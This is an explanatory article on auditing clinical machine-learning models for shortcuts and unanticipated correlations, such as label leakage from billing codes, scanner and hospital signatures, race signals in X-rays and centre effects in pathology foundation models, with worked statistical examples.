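# Auditing clinical machine learning models for correlations their developers did not anticipate

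## What a clinical model learns and what an audit looks for

A clinical machine learning model is a program that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray or the entries in a hospital record, and predicts, for example, that a hip is broken or that the patient is likely to die before discharge. A training procedure, not a person, derives the rule for making these predictions from thousands of past cases, and it keeps whatever helped to predict the answer. Much of that information reflects the patient's condition, but some may reflect the make of the scanner, the habits of the staff who fill in the record, or a treatment that a doctor had already started. An audit tries to find out which of these a model depends on and whether that dependence will harm patients. The difficult correlations to audit are those the developers never thought to look for.

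### How developers make a clinical model

Most clinical machine learning models are trained by supervised learning on past cases, each labeled with the answer the model should predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Developers keep some of the cases out of training and measure the finished model on them. These cases, called the internal test set, are new to the model but come from the same source as the training cases.

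Milvue SmartUrgences, a commercial program that marks fractures on X-rays, is an example of a model that learns from images. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was trained on 121,808 sets of X-rays from French radiology centres. Radiologists drew frames around the abnormalities and agreed on them, and their annotations served as labels. The program computes a confidence value for each possible finding and reports "YES" above 0.90, "DOUBT" between 0.10 and 0.90, and "NO" below 0.10.

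In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an example from health records to expose a flaw. They used 422,534 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The input was the list of diagnostic codes for the admission, the standard codes that American hospitals use for billing. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, which happened in 8,417 admissions. They split the admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. No expert had to label anything, because the record already held the outcome.

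### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Christensen and colleagues tested the fracture program on 539 patients aged 60 or over in two emergency departments. A panel of radiologists and surgeons decided which patients had a broken hip without seeing the program's output.

| Program's answer | Hip fracture | No hip fracture |
|---|---|---|
| YES | 186 | 40 |
| NO | 5 | 256 |
| DOUBT | 2 | 50 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. It was 97.4% (186 of 191) with the doubtful cases excluded, as in the researchers' main analysis. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, and it was 86.5% (256 of 296).

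Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. If every "DOUBT" counts as a "NO", sensitivity is 96.4% and specificity is 88.4%. If every "DOUBT" counts as a fracture, they are 97.4% and 74%. With the same model, the lower threshold catches two more fractures but raises fifty more false alarms.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two patients who died had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who survived had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC is popular for rare outcomes because accuracy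 is nearly useless for them. In the Boston data, a model that predicted survival for every patient would be right 98% of the time and have a sensitivity of zero.

Ramadan and colleagues' three models reached AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* reports 0.93 to 0.94 for the same outcome, using deep networks given patients' entire raw records, including notes, at two other American centres. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and the set-up differ, but it is still odd that models using only billing codes did better than models using the full record.

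The explanation is that staff finalise the codes only after the patient has left the hospital or died there. Cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care" were among the strongest predictors in the simplest of the three models. Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies some days later after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, when a warning might help, the only entry would be abdominal pain. The AUC of 0.976 was calculated correctly, but the test cases included information from later in the stay, just as the training cases did, and an AUC doesn't show which part of the input produced the ranking.

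### Cues, confounders and shortcuts

A cue is anything in the input that carries information about the label, whether or not it is medically relevant. A fracture line, the patient's age and a palliative-care code are all cues. A training procedure treats them alike, but an auditor has to distinguish between them.

The fracture line is a real sign of disease because the break causes it. A radiologist would look for the line, and a model that relies on it does what its developers intended.

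Age is a harder case because it is both a confounder and a legitimate risk factor. A confounder is a variable that influences both the input and the label and so links them. Older people break their hips more often, and their age shows in the image as thinner bone and worn joints, even when nobody enters a date of birth. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) notes that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that a model without such information may perform worse. It also notes that using this information can harm atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. Age is proper evidence for a model that estimates a person's risk of fracture, but a model meant to find fractures in the image is taking a shortcut if it reports one because the bone looks old.

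The palliative-care code is a trace of treatment. A clinician concluded that the patient was gravely ill and changed the care, and the code records that decision. The confounder is the severity of the illness, which leads to both the code and the death. The code is a very strong predictor of death. In the simplest model, it multiplied the odds of death by 98, with the other codes held constant. In images, such traces are visible objects. *ShortKit-ML*, a software framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions chest drains, the tubes that let air or fluid out of the chest, among the artefacts that models have relied on.

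A shortcut is a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the development data, but that is not the medical evidence the model is meant to use. A dataset can contain cues that would work as shortcuts, but they become shortcuts only when a model relies on them. A confounder is a variable in the world, and it may not appear in the records at all. Machine learning papers often blur the two terms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning and adds that shortcuts can arise without one. For example, a chest drain can predict the diagnosis of a collapsed lung without any third variable, because the drain follows from the diagnosis.

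An unanticipated correlation is a link between a cue and the label that the developers had not listed as a risk before testing. This is a fact about the developers as much as about the data. The palliative-care code could surprise one team and head another team's list. (It ought not to surprise anyone who works with the Boston records: the documentation of that database warns against using an admission's codes to predict the outcome of the same admission.)

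*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning" and used it to group failures that researchers had described under separate names. In its smallest demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have solved the original task, so no test on pictures with the original layout can show which of them a network uses.

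Animal psychologists knew of this problem long before machine learning. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face, and that he failed when he could not see the questioner. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) is one of many papers that now use the horse's name for shortcut learning in machines.

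Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. In medicine, it is risky to wait for that failure before identifying a shortcut.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, warns that data from other hospitals can contain the same shortcut, so the model still scores well on it. Defining a shortcut in terms of the intended evidence covers these cases, but someone has to specify what that evidence is.

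### Why the use decides

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. 44% applied the term to correlations that fail to hold on new data, 36% to those irrelevant to the task, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to those a human would not use, with some papers in several groups. One of their examples is a pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token, which technicians place on the patient at slightly different spots in different hospitals. The token is spurious by all four criteria, but the criteria can conflict on other cues. For example, a faint texture that no radiologist can see might be good evidence of disease, yet a rule that models must only use what doctors use would exclude it.

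Whether a clinical model should rely on a particular correlation depends largely on the model's intended use. *Development of Deep Learning Models for Predicting In-Hospital Mortality* describes a Japanese model that uses diagnoses and treatments from the first day in hospital and reaches an AUC of 0.945. Its developers propose it for risk adjustment, which means accounting for how ill patients were when researchers compare groups of them. First-day treatment is a reasonable measure of how ill patients were, though less so if the comparison is between hospitals that treat equally ill patients differently.

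The model in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* also predicts death in hospital, but it uses only data available up to the moment a doctor orders the admission. The hospital wanted its teams to hold more conversations about the goals of care soon after patients arrived, and the teams can act on a prediction made at that moment. Including a palliative-care code would defeat the model's purpose, because the code would pick out patients whose doctors had already had the conversation.

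### Three questions for an audit

An audit has to keep three questions apart:

- Is the correlation in the data?
- Does the model rely on it?
- Would that reliance harm patients where the model is used?

An auditor can tell from the data alone whether a correlation exists. In the chest X-rays that Brown and colleagues used, patients with an effusion (fluid around the lungs) were 51.3 years old on average, and patients without one were 48.2. In their skin images, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions.

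Whether a model relies on a correlation depends on the model, and the size of the correlation is a poor guide. Brown and colleagues trained many versions of each model that encoded more or less information about age, and checked whether the difference in performance between age groups changed accordingly. When they removed cases to widen the age gap for effusion to 11.2 years, it changed strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.67 in absolute value. For acne, the age gap was larger, but the rank correlation was only 0.18 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The acne model still performed much worse on older patients, probably because of something other than an age shortcut, although the result can't rule out a small one. A model can also encode an attribute, meaning that the attribute can be inferred from the model's internal values, without relying on it for the prediction.

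Whether relying on a correlation does harm depends on where and when the model is used, and on any distribution shift, meaning a difference between the development data and the data the model is later used on. *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* reports that a model for grading fractures of the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone below the hip joint, had a mean AUC of 0.958 on its internal test set and 0.748 on an external one. A drop this large is bad for patients whatever its cause, but it does not establish that the model relied on a shortcut. The model also graded CT scans more accurately than X-rays (85% against 75%), so a different mix of scans could account for part of the drop. With the palliative-care code, by contrast, the test results look excellent, but the model does harm on the ward because the code is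 missing for the very patients who need a warning.

These questions apply only to correlations that someone has already named. When developers can list a risk in advance, they can test for it directly. For example, they can remove the palliative-care code, retrain the model and measure how far the AUC falls. To find unlisted risks, auditors must first look for candidates in the model's errors, its internal values or odd patterns in the data, and a person with clinical knowledge must then judge them. Automatic searches replace some of that judgement with assumptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that many of these searches rely on shortcuts being easier to learn than the relevant evidence, or on some cases in the data lacking the shortcut, and that they can miss a correlation that violates the assumption.

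Ramadan and colleagues found a possible example in one of their models, where the 17th most important code was a superficial injury to the cornea (a scratch on the eye), which few people would expect to help predict death. They suggest that clinicians document such a minor injury only when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code indicates low risk. This is plausible, but the importance ranking measures how much a code helped the model, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The explanation therefore remains a guess until someone reads the charts of the patients who have the code.

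## Why large networks learn correlations nobody intended

Ramadan and colleagues could spot the code for a scratched cornea in a list of important codes because every input to their models had a name. A neural network that reads X-rays has no such list of named inputs, and it can use many more cues.

### What training rewards

Training minimises a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, averaged over the training cases. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is the logarithmic loss, which for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 1 bit per case. The loss is 0.15 bits when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 3.3 bits when it gives 10%.

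Each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The inputs and labels determine that direction, regardless of why they go together. If chest drains predict a collapsed lung, the weights that respond to drains grow, just as the weights that respond to the lung's edge do.

A constructed example with two cues shows the effect. It has 1,000 patients with a disease and 1,000 without it. The first cue, a medical sign, agrees with the label in 80% of cases, since it is present in 80% of ill patients and absent in 80% of healthy ones. The second, a trace of treatment, agrees with the label in 90% of cases. Among patients with the same label, the two cues are independent. The resulting counts are as follows.

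| Sign | Trace | With the disease | Without the disease | Best estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| absent | present | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| present | absent | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| absent | absent | 20 | 720 | 3% |

The sign is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, so its presence multiplies the odds of disease by 4 and its absence divides them by 4. For the trace, the factor is 9. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the optimal weights are ln 4 = 1.39 for the sign and ln 9 = 2.20 for the trace. The model adds each weight if the feature is present, subtracts it if the feature is absent, and predicts disease if the total is above zero. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the model predicts disease exactly when the trace is present, whether or not the sign is.

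| Cues the model uses | Loss (bits per case) | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| sign only | 0.72 | 80% | 0.80 |
| trace only | 0.47 | 90% | 0.90 |
| both | 0.36 | 90% | 0.954 |

The sign does improve the ranking, so the AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.954 when the model uses both cues. But the model misses 100 of the 1,000 ill patients, all those without the trace, whom nobody has treated yet. A model that used the sign alone would catch the eighty of them who have it, but its accuracy is ten points lower, so a developer who picked the model with the best score would reject it.

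The training worked correctly here. The weights are the best possible ones for this hospital's data, even if they might do badly at a hospital that treats its patients differently. More data of the same kind would not change them, but better medical evidence would. With a second independent sign as good as the first, the pair would have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to outweigh the trace when both signs agree.

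### Simple cues come first

Both cues in the example are ready-made inputs. In an image, the network has to build its own detector for each cue, and some detectors are much easier to build than others. A chest drain appears as a bright, sharp-edged line that looks similar in every patient, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint and easy to confuse with a rib or a fold of skin. Training tends to settle on rules that use easily fitted cues before it finds more complicated rules, which is called simplicity bias.

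This can favour a shortcut even over perfect medical evidence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a model with two inputs. The first is a core cue of strength c that always agrees with the label. The second has strength s and agrees with the label only in a share α of cases. Strength here is simply the size of the numbers in which the cue arrives. The shortcut dominates early learning when

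s(2α − 1) > c.

Each side measures how closely an input lines up with the label on average. If the weights start at zero, this is also how fast each weight grows at first. For a trace that agrees with the label in 90% of cases, 2α − 1 is 0.8, so its weight initially grows faster than the core cue's if the trace is more than 1.25 times as strong, even though the core cue always agrees with the label.

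The cue a model learns first slows its learning of the others. Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which shrinks as the model's errors shrink. At the start of the two-cue example, the model predicts 50% for everyone, so its average error is 0.5. The sign agrees with the label 60 percentage points more often than it disagrees, so the gradient on its weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Once the model has fitted the trace, the average error is 0.18 and the gradient on the sign's weight is 0.108, about a third as large. In a model this small, the sign's weight will still reach 1.39 if training continues for long enough. A network that first has to learn to detect a faint sign may finish training without doing so. Researchers call this gradient starvation, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) lists it among the explanations of simplicity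 bias.

Their own analysis concerns cases where the shortcut adds no information about the label once the core cue is known. In one example, the label is "boat", the core cue is the boat and the shortcut is the blue background. To measure the model's reliance on the background, they swap the boat for an unrelated object, keep the background, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

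Bombari and Mondelli prove that, for linear regression with plenty of data, a model's reliance on an unintended correlation nearly vanishes when training includes no regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Developers add this penalty because it usually keeps a model from fitting noise. Under the paper's assumptions, the penalty that gives the lowest loss on new data from the same source lies in a range where reliance is above zero and still rising as the penalty increases. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out cases from that source therefore also tunes the model towards the unintended correlation, and the held-out score does not reveal it.

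They also make simplicity measurable by defining a cue as simple if its pixels vary together in a few dominant patterns, as those of a uniform blue background do. Evening out these patterns in photographs of boats and trucks reduced reliance on the background but raised the loss on ordinary test images.

### More data and larger models

It would be convenient if more data or a bigger network solved the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that more data can push a model either way. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits it wastes on every case because its predictions are imperfect. With N cases,

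total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × waste per case.

The length of a rule's description is fixed, but the number of bits wasted by inaccurate predictions grows with the number of cases, N. Simple rules therefore give the smallest total on small datasets, and more complicated, more accurate rules do so on large ones. In the two-cue example, adding the sign to a model that already uses the trace saves 0.105 bits per case. If a detector for the sign took 1,000 bits to describe, adding it would reduce the total only after about 9,500 cases.

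A larger dataset helps when the medical evidence is complicated but more predictive than a crude shortcut. It can also hurt, because some shortcuts are complicated too. For example, a model may have to recognise many separate marks to work out which source an image came from. Such shortcuts become worth learning only when the dataset is large, and a model that used the medical evidence when trained on a moderate-sized dataset may then stop using it.

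Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was above or below 5. The simple shortcut was the digit's colour, and the complicated shortcut was a small watermark from a bank of random patterns that differed between sources. They predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch from one cue to another, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switches. In the watermark experiment, networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes. These results support the theory well, but in a setting built to fit it. Cues in hospital data overlap and are only partly predictive, as Marty and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can yet calculate the safe size for a clinical dataset.

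*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that larger networks rely more on spurious correlations. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training case correctly. The researchers trained networks of increasing width to tell whether people in celebrity photographs were blonde. Hair colour was correlated with gender in these pictures, and blonde men were the smallest subgroup. To counter the correlation, they gave cases from small subgroups extra weight in training.

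The narrowest network was wrong on 25.6% of test cases in its worst subgroup. Networks wide enough to fit all the training cases were better on average, but their error in the worst subgroup exceeded 60%. The pattern was the same in a task that involved distinguishing water birds from land birds, where the shortcut was the background. Worst-subgroup error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the overparameterised ones.

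Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A large network can fit an exception to its rule by using incidental details of that image, and training tends towards rules that leave few exceptions to memorise. Among the 2,000 patients in the two-cue example, a rule based on the trace leaves 200 exceptions, while one based on the sign leaves 400. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so giving them extra weight forces it to learn a rule that covers them. The extra weight has little effect on a large model because it has already fitted those cases.

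Size was not harmful in itself, though. In the researchers' simulations, larger models did better on every subgroup once the shortcut agreed with the label in only half of the training cases. For the photographs, they discarded images until all subgroups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-subgroup error of 15.1%. Its average error, 11.1%, was about the same as that of the small network trained on all the images.

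Developers can reweight or balance subgroups only if they know which subgroups to form. When nobody has anticipated a correlation, they lack that knowledge and fall back on ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave poor results in the worst subgroup at every model size, so using a smaller network does not prevent the problem.

Bombari and Mondelli's theory is consistent with this. They show that a simplified large network behaves like a linear model with a penalty on its weights, even when the developer sets no penalty, and so it keeps some reliance on the shortcut. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the amount of data and the shape of the network's non-linear function. If the developer sets no penalty, the hidden penalty does not depend on the number of weights once that number is very large. The theory explains why large models retain shortcuts,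 but it gives no reason to expect that making them larger will always increase their reliance on shortcuts.

Many developers now start from a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. Marty and colleagues suggest that this could help because such a network already has complex features, which make the proper evidence easier to learn. But *ShortKit-ML* points to the risk that a shortcut in the original network passes to the many clinical models developers build on it.

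### Cues that people cannot see

A team that knew its model might use chest drains could look for them in the images, but many cues are not visible. An X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels holds 102,400 brightness values, and a difference far too faint to notice in any one of them can be obvious in their sum. Suppose that 10,000 pixels are each brighter on average in one group of patients by 0.03 standard deviations, and that the pixels vary independently. The groups' sums then differ by three standard deviations, and a model that adds up the pixels has an AUC of 0.98. Neighbouring pixels in a real X-ray are strongly correlated, so the sum separates the groups less well, but it can still separate them much better than any single pixel does.

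Developers also cannot identify the cue just by inspecting the finished network. Each layer turns its inputs into hundreds or thousands of unlabeled intermediate values. One of them might respond to a mixture of bone density, image contrast and the position of the patient's arms. To find out what a value represents, someone has to propose a meaning and test it.

Some of this hidden information is medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that networks can estimate smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and patients' pain levels from knee X-rays. Whether or not a cue is useful, developers are unlikely to list it as a risk if nobody can see it.

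#### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists had generally assumed nobody could do. The main experiments used three American collections of chest X-rays with between 53,000 and 91,000 patients each. A network trained on one of them, MIMIC-CXR, reached an AUC of 0.98 for Asian, Black and White patients alike on its internal test set. When networks were trained on one collection and tested on another, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for every pairing. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck, with somewhat lower AUCs in several cases.

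The researchers then tried to find the cue. They checked whether known differences between the groups could account for the result by predicting race from those differences alone:

- body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55
- breast density and age together gave 0.61, against 0.81 for the mammograms themselves
- the diagnoses gave at most 0.61
- age, sex, disease and body build combined gave at most 0.65

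Restricting the data to one hospital or one make of equipment made little difference, but a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group had a markedly lower AUC of 0.75. Disease may therefore play some part, although balancing a dataset usually also means discarding cases, which could lower the AUC by itself.

Degrading the images did not isolate the cue either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It was between 0.74 and 0.80 with added noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 with blurring. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They also kept working after a filter had removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

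The result is solid for chest X-rays because it draws on many patients and three separate collections, but it does not carry over to every kind of image. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues tentatively attribute that lower score to how Jabbour's group trained its network. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and the race predictions transferred poorly to another institution. The experiments suggested that these networks predicted race indirectly, through confounders that differ between racial groups.

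Gichoya and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that models appear to use their ability to predict race from medical images to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They trained networks to predict race, which does not show whether a network trained to find pneumonia uses the same information, and they acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparity. They did establish that the information is present in nearly every part of the image, and that a team of radiologists and engineers searched for its source and could not find it.

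#### Beans, beer and knees

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to train a standard network, ResNet18, to predict whether patients abstained from refried beans or from beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (ZME Science reports the same figures as accuracies, a different measure.) Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the models had not uncovered "a hidden truth about beans or beer".

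The likely explanation is a chain of confounders. The same group had shown the first link in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), which identified with over 95% accuracy the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken, and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. In the later study, according to ZME Science, networks predicted the site with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. Eating and drinking habits vary with all of these, and the differences need not be large. If there were only two clinics, and 63% of people who avoid beans attended the first, compared with 37% of everyone else, recognising the clinic would be enough for an AUC of 0.63.

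A knee X-ray does show a person's sex, and men and women may well differ in how much beer they drink, so press accounts overstate the result when they present it, as they tend to, as a prediction from nothing. The labels are absurd as diagnoses, but the correlations behind them can be real, which makes them harder to dismiss than random noise. A team with a more plausible label, such as the risk of needing a knee replacement, could get an AUC of 0.73 in the same way and publish it as a medical discovery. Saliency maps, which mark the regions of the X-ray that supposedly influenced the prediction, would not necessarily warn them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the bean predictions came with such maps and that the maps were spurious.

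Health Imaging reports the researchers' caution that a network able to detect an X-ray's site or year does not necessarily rely on it in another task. Their attempts to remove such cues are more worrying for developers. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, reports that these attempts were only marginally successful. When the team blocked one cue, the network picked up another that it had not previously used. Few developers would have thought to remove the year an X-ray was taken, yet a network could detect it from the image.

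## How medical care puts misleading correlations into the data

A network that can identify which clinic took a knee X-ray can use that information to predict the label only if patients at different clinics also differ in the label. Ordinary medical care creates such correlations through its equipment and through what clinicians do once they suspect a disease. Researchers add more when they choose which cases to collect and what to use as the label. If a correlation also exists at other hospitals, a model that relies on it will do just as well there, and external validation (testing on cases from a hospital, region or period that contributed no training data) will not expose it.

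### Equipment and settings

Hospitals use different scanners, settings and image compression, and these differences show up in the images. Hospitals also treat different patients, which makes the hospital a confounder.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) covers 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a health care network in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify an X-ray's source did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

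These two facts are enough for a high score without any medical evidence. For a cue that is either present or absent,

AUC = ½ × (1 + share of positive cases with the cue − share of negative cases with the cue).

If the test images had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the cases without pneumonia. Ranking cases by hospital alone would then give an AUC of 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

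Their actual pneumonia network, trained on both hospitals, had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai cases alone and 0.733 on the NIH cases alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, so the combined result overstated how well the network detected pneumonia. On the Indiana X-rays its AUC was 0.815, no worse than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on a single hospital. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so these three figures are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that pooling the hospitals' data harmed the network.

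The metal token that Bell and Wang use as an example comes from this study, although the researchers saw it in the network trained to recognise hospitals, not the pneumonia network. Covering the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

Links of this kind also arise inside a single hospital. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The researchers learned why only later, when they looked through the images by hand and found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). But few of these X-rays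 came from the emergency department, and by the formula above, the department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51, so it was almost worthless as a shortcut even though the network could recognise it perfectly.

Machines of the same model leave different marks on their images too. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied images of the calves of 295 people, taken with two machines of the same model. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, here in the legs). The researchers corrected the faults they could find, such as broken sensors and ring-shaped noise, but a network still identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0. A patch of 3 by 3 millimetres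 was enough for an AUC of 0.98.

Bender and colleagues then picked subsets of the patients in which illness was correlated with one machine to varying degrees, and trained networks to detect the disease. At a correlation of 0.5 in a balanced dataset, one machine has scanned three quarters of the ill patients and the other machine has scanned three quarters of the healthy ones. The specificity of a network trained at that level differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. Without the correlation, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance. The machine was also much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was about 0.77, and Bender and colleagues think this made the networks more likely to rely on the shortcut.

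The study shows that networks will use such a mark if it is predictive in their training data. The researchers set the correlation themselves, so the study does not measure how often such marks are predictive in real data. Both machines were also in the same hospital and were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

A link between equipment and disease usually weakens or disappears at another hospital, which has different machines and patients, so external validation is a good test for it. External validation is less likely to reveal the link when hospitals everywhere reserve the equipment for the same kind of patient, as they do with portable X-ray machines for people too ill to leave their beds.

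### Centre signatures in foundation models

Many of the pretrained networks that developers now build on are foundation models, which are large and general-purpose. A foundation model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. In pathology, where the images are of stained tissue slices, the embeddings strongly reflect which medical centre made the slide. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes this to differences in staining, scanners, laboratory protocols and even surgical technique.

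De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, and then calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre,

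with both counts added up over all images. Below 1, the centre shapes the embeddings more than the cancer does. Nine of the ten models were below 1, and the best, Virchow2, reached 1.2. From the embeddings of a model called Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

The signature also caused mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by its nearest neighbours and, when the classification was wrong, checked which neighbours had caused the error. If centres had no effect, a fifth of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre.

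Later work has found the same problem in newer models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877, and that standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings for the centre did not fully remove the loss of accuracy between centres. These scores are not comparable with de Jong's because, as *HERO* (2026) explains, the newer index counts only two sorts of neighbour: those with the same tissue class from another centre, and those from the same centre with another class. The index is the first group's share of the total, so it runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the two groups are the same size. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure on 20 models and ranked them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, which suggests that robustness depends largely on the model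 and not much on the test images.

A centre's signature in the embeddings does not necessarily affect the diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested this by training whole-slide classifiers on data in which the centre and the label were increasingly correlated. Accuracy fell for most combinations of model and dataset as the correlation rose. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on breast cancer slides even when the correlation was strong. Both had learned from images paired with text, but two models are too few to show that the text made the difference.

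A small classifier trained on a foundation model's features from two centres' slides can learn to predict the label from each centre's signature, even though the foundation model never saw the label. At a third centre, the signature will be different and its link to the label will probably be gone, so external validation can reveal this shortcut, as it can with an ordinary network.

### What clinicians do before the diagnosis

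Clinicians act on a suspicion before anyone records the diagnosis later used as the label. They order a blood test, send a portable machine to the bedside, lay a ruler next to a worrying mole or put in a chest drain, and the data record these actions. A missing test result can also be informative, because it often means that nobody thought the patient needed the test. Both the recorded actions and the missing results can predict the label in the same way as the palliative-care code.

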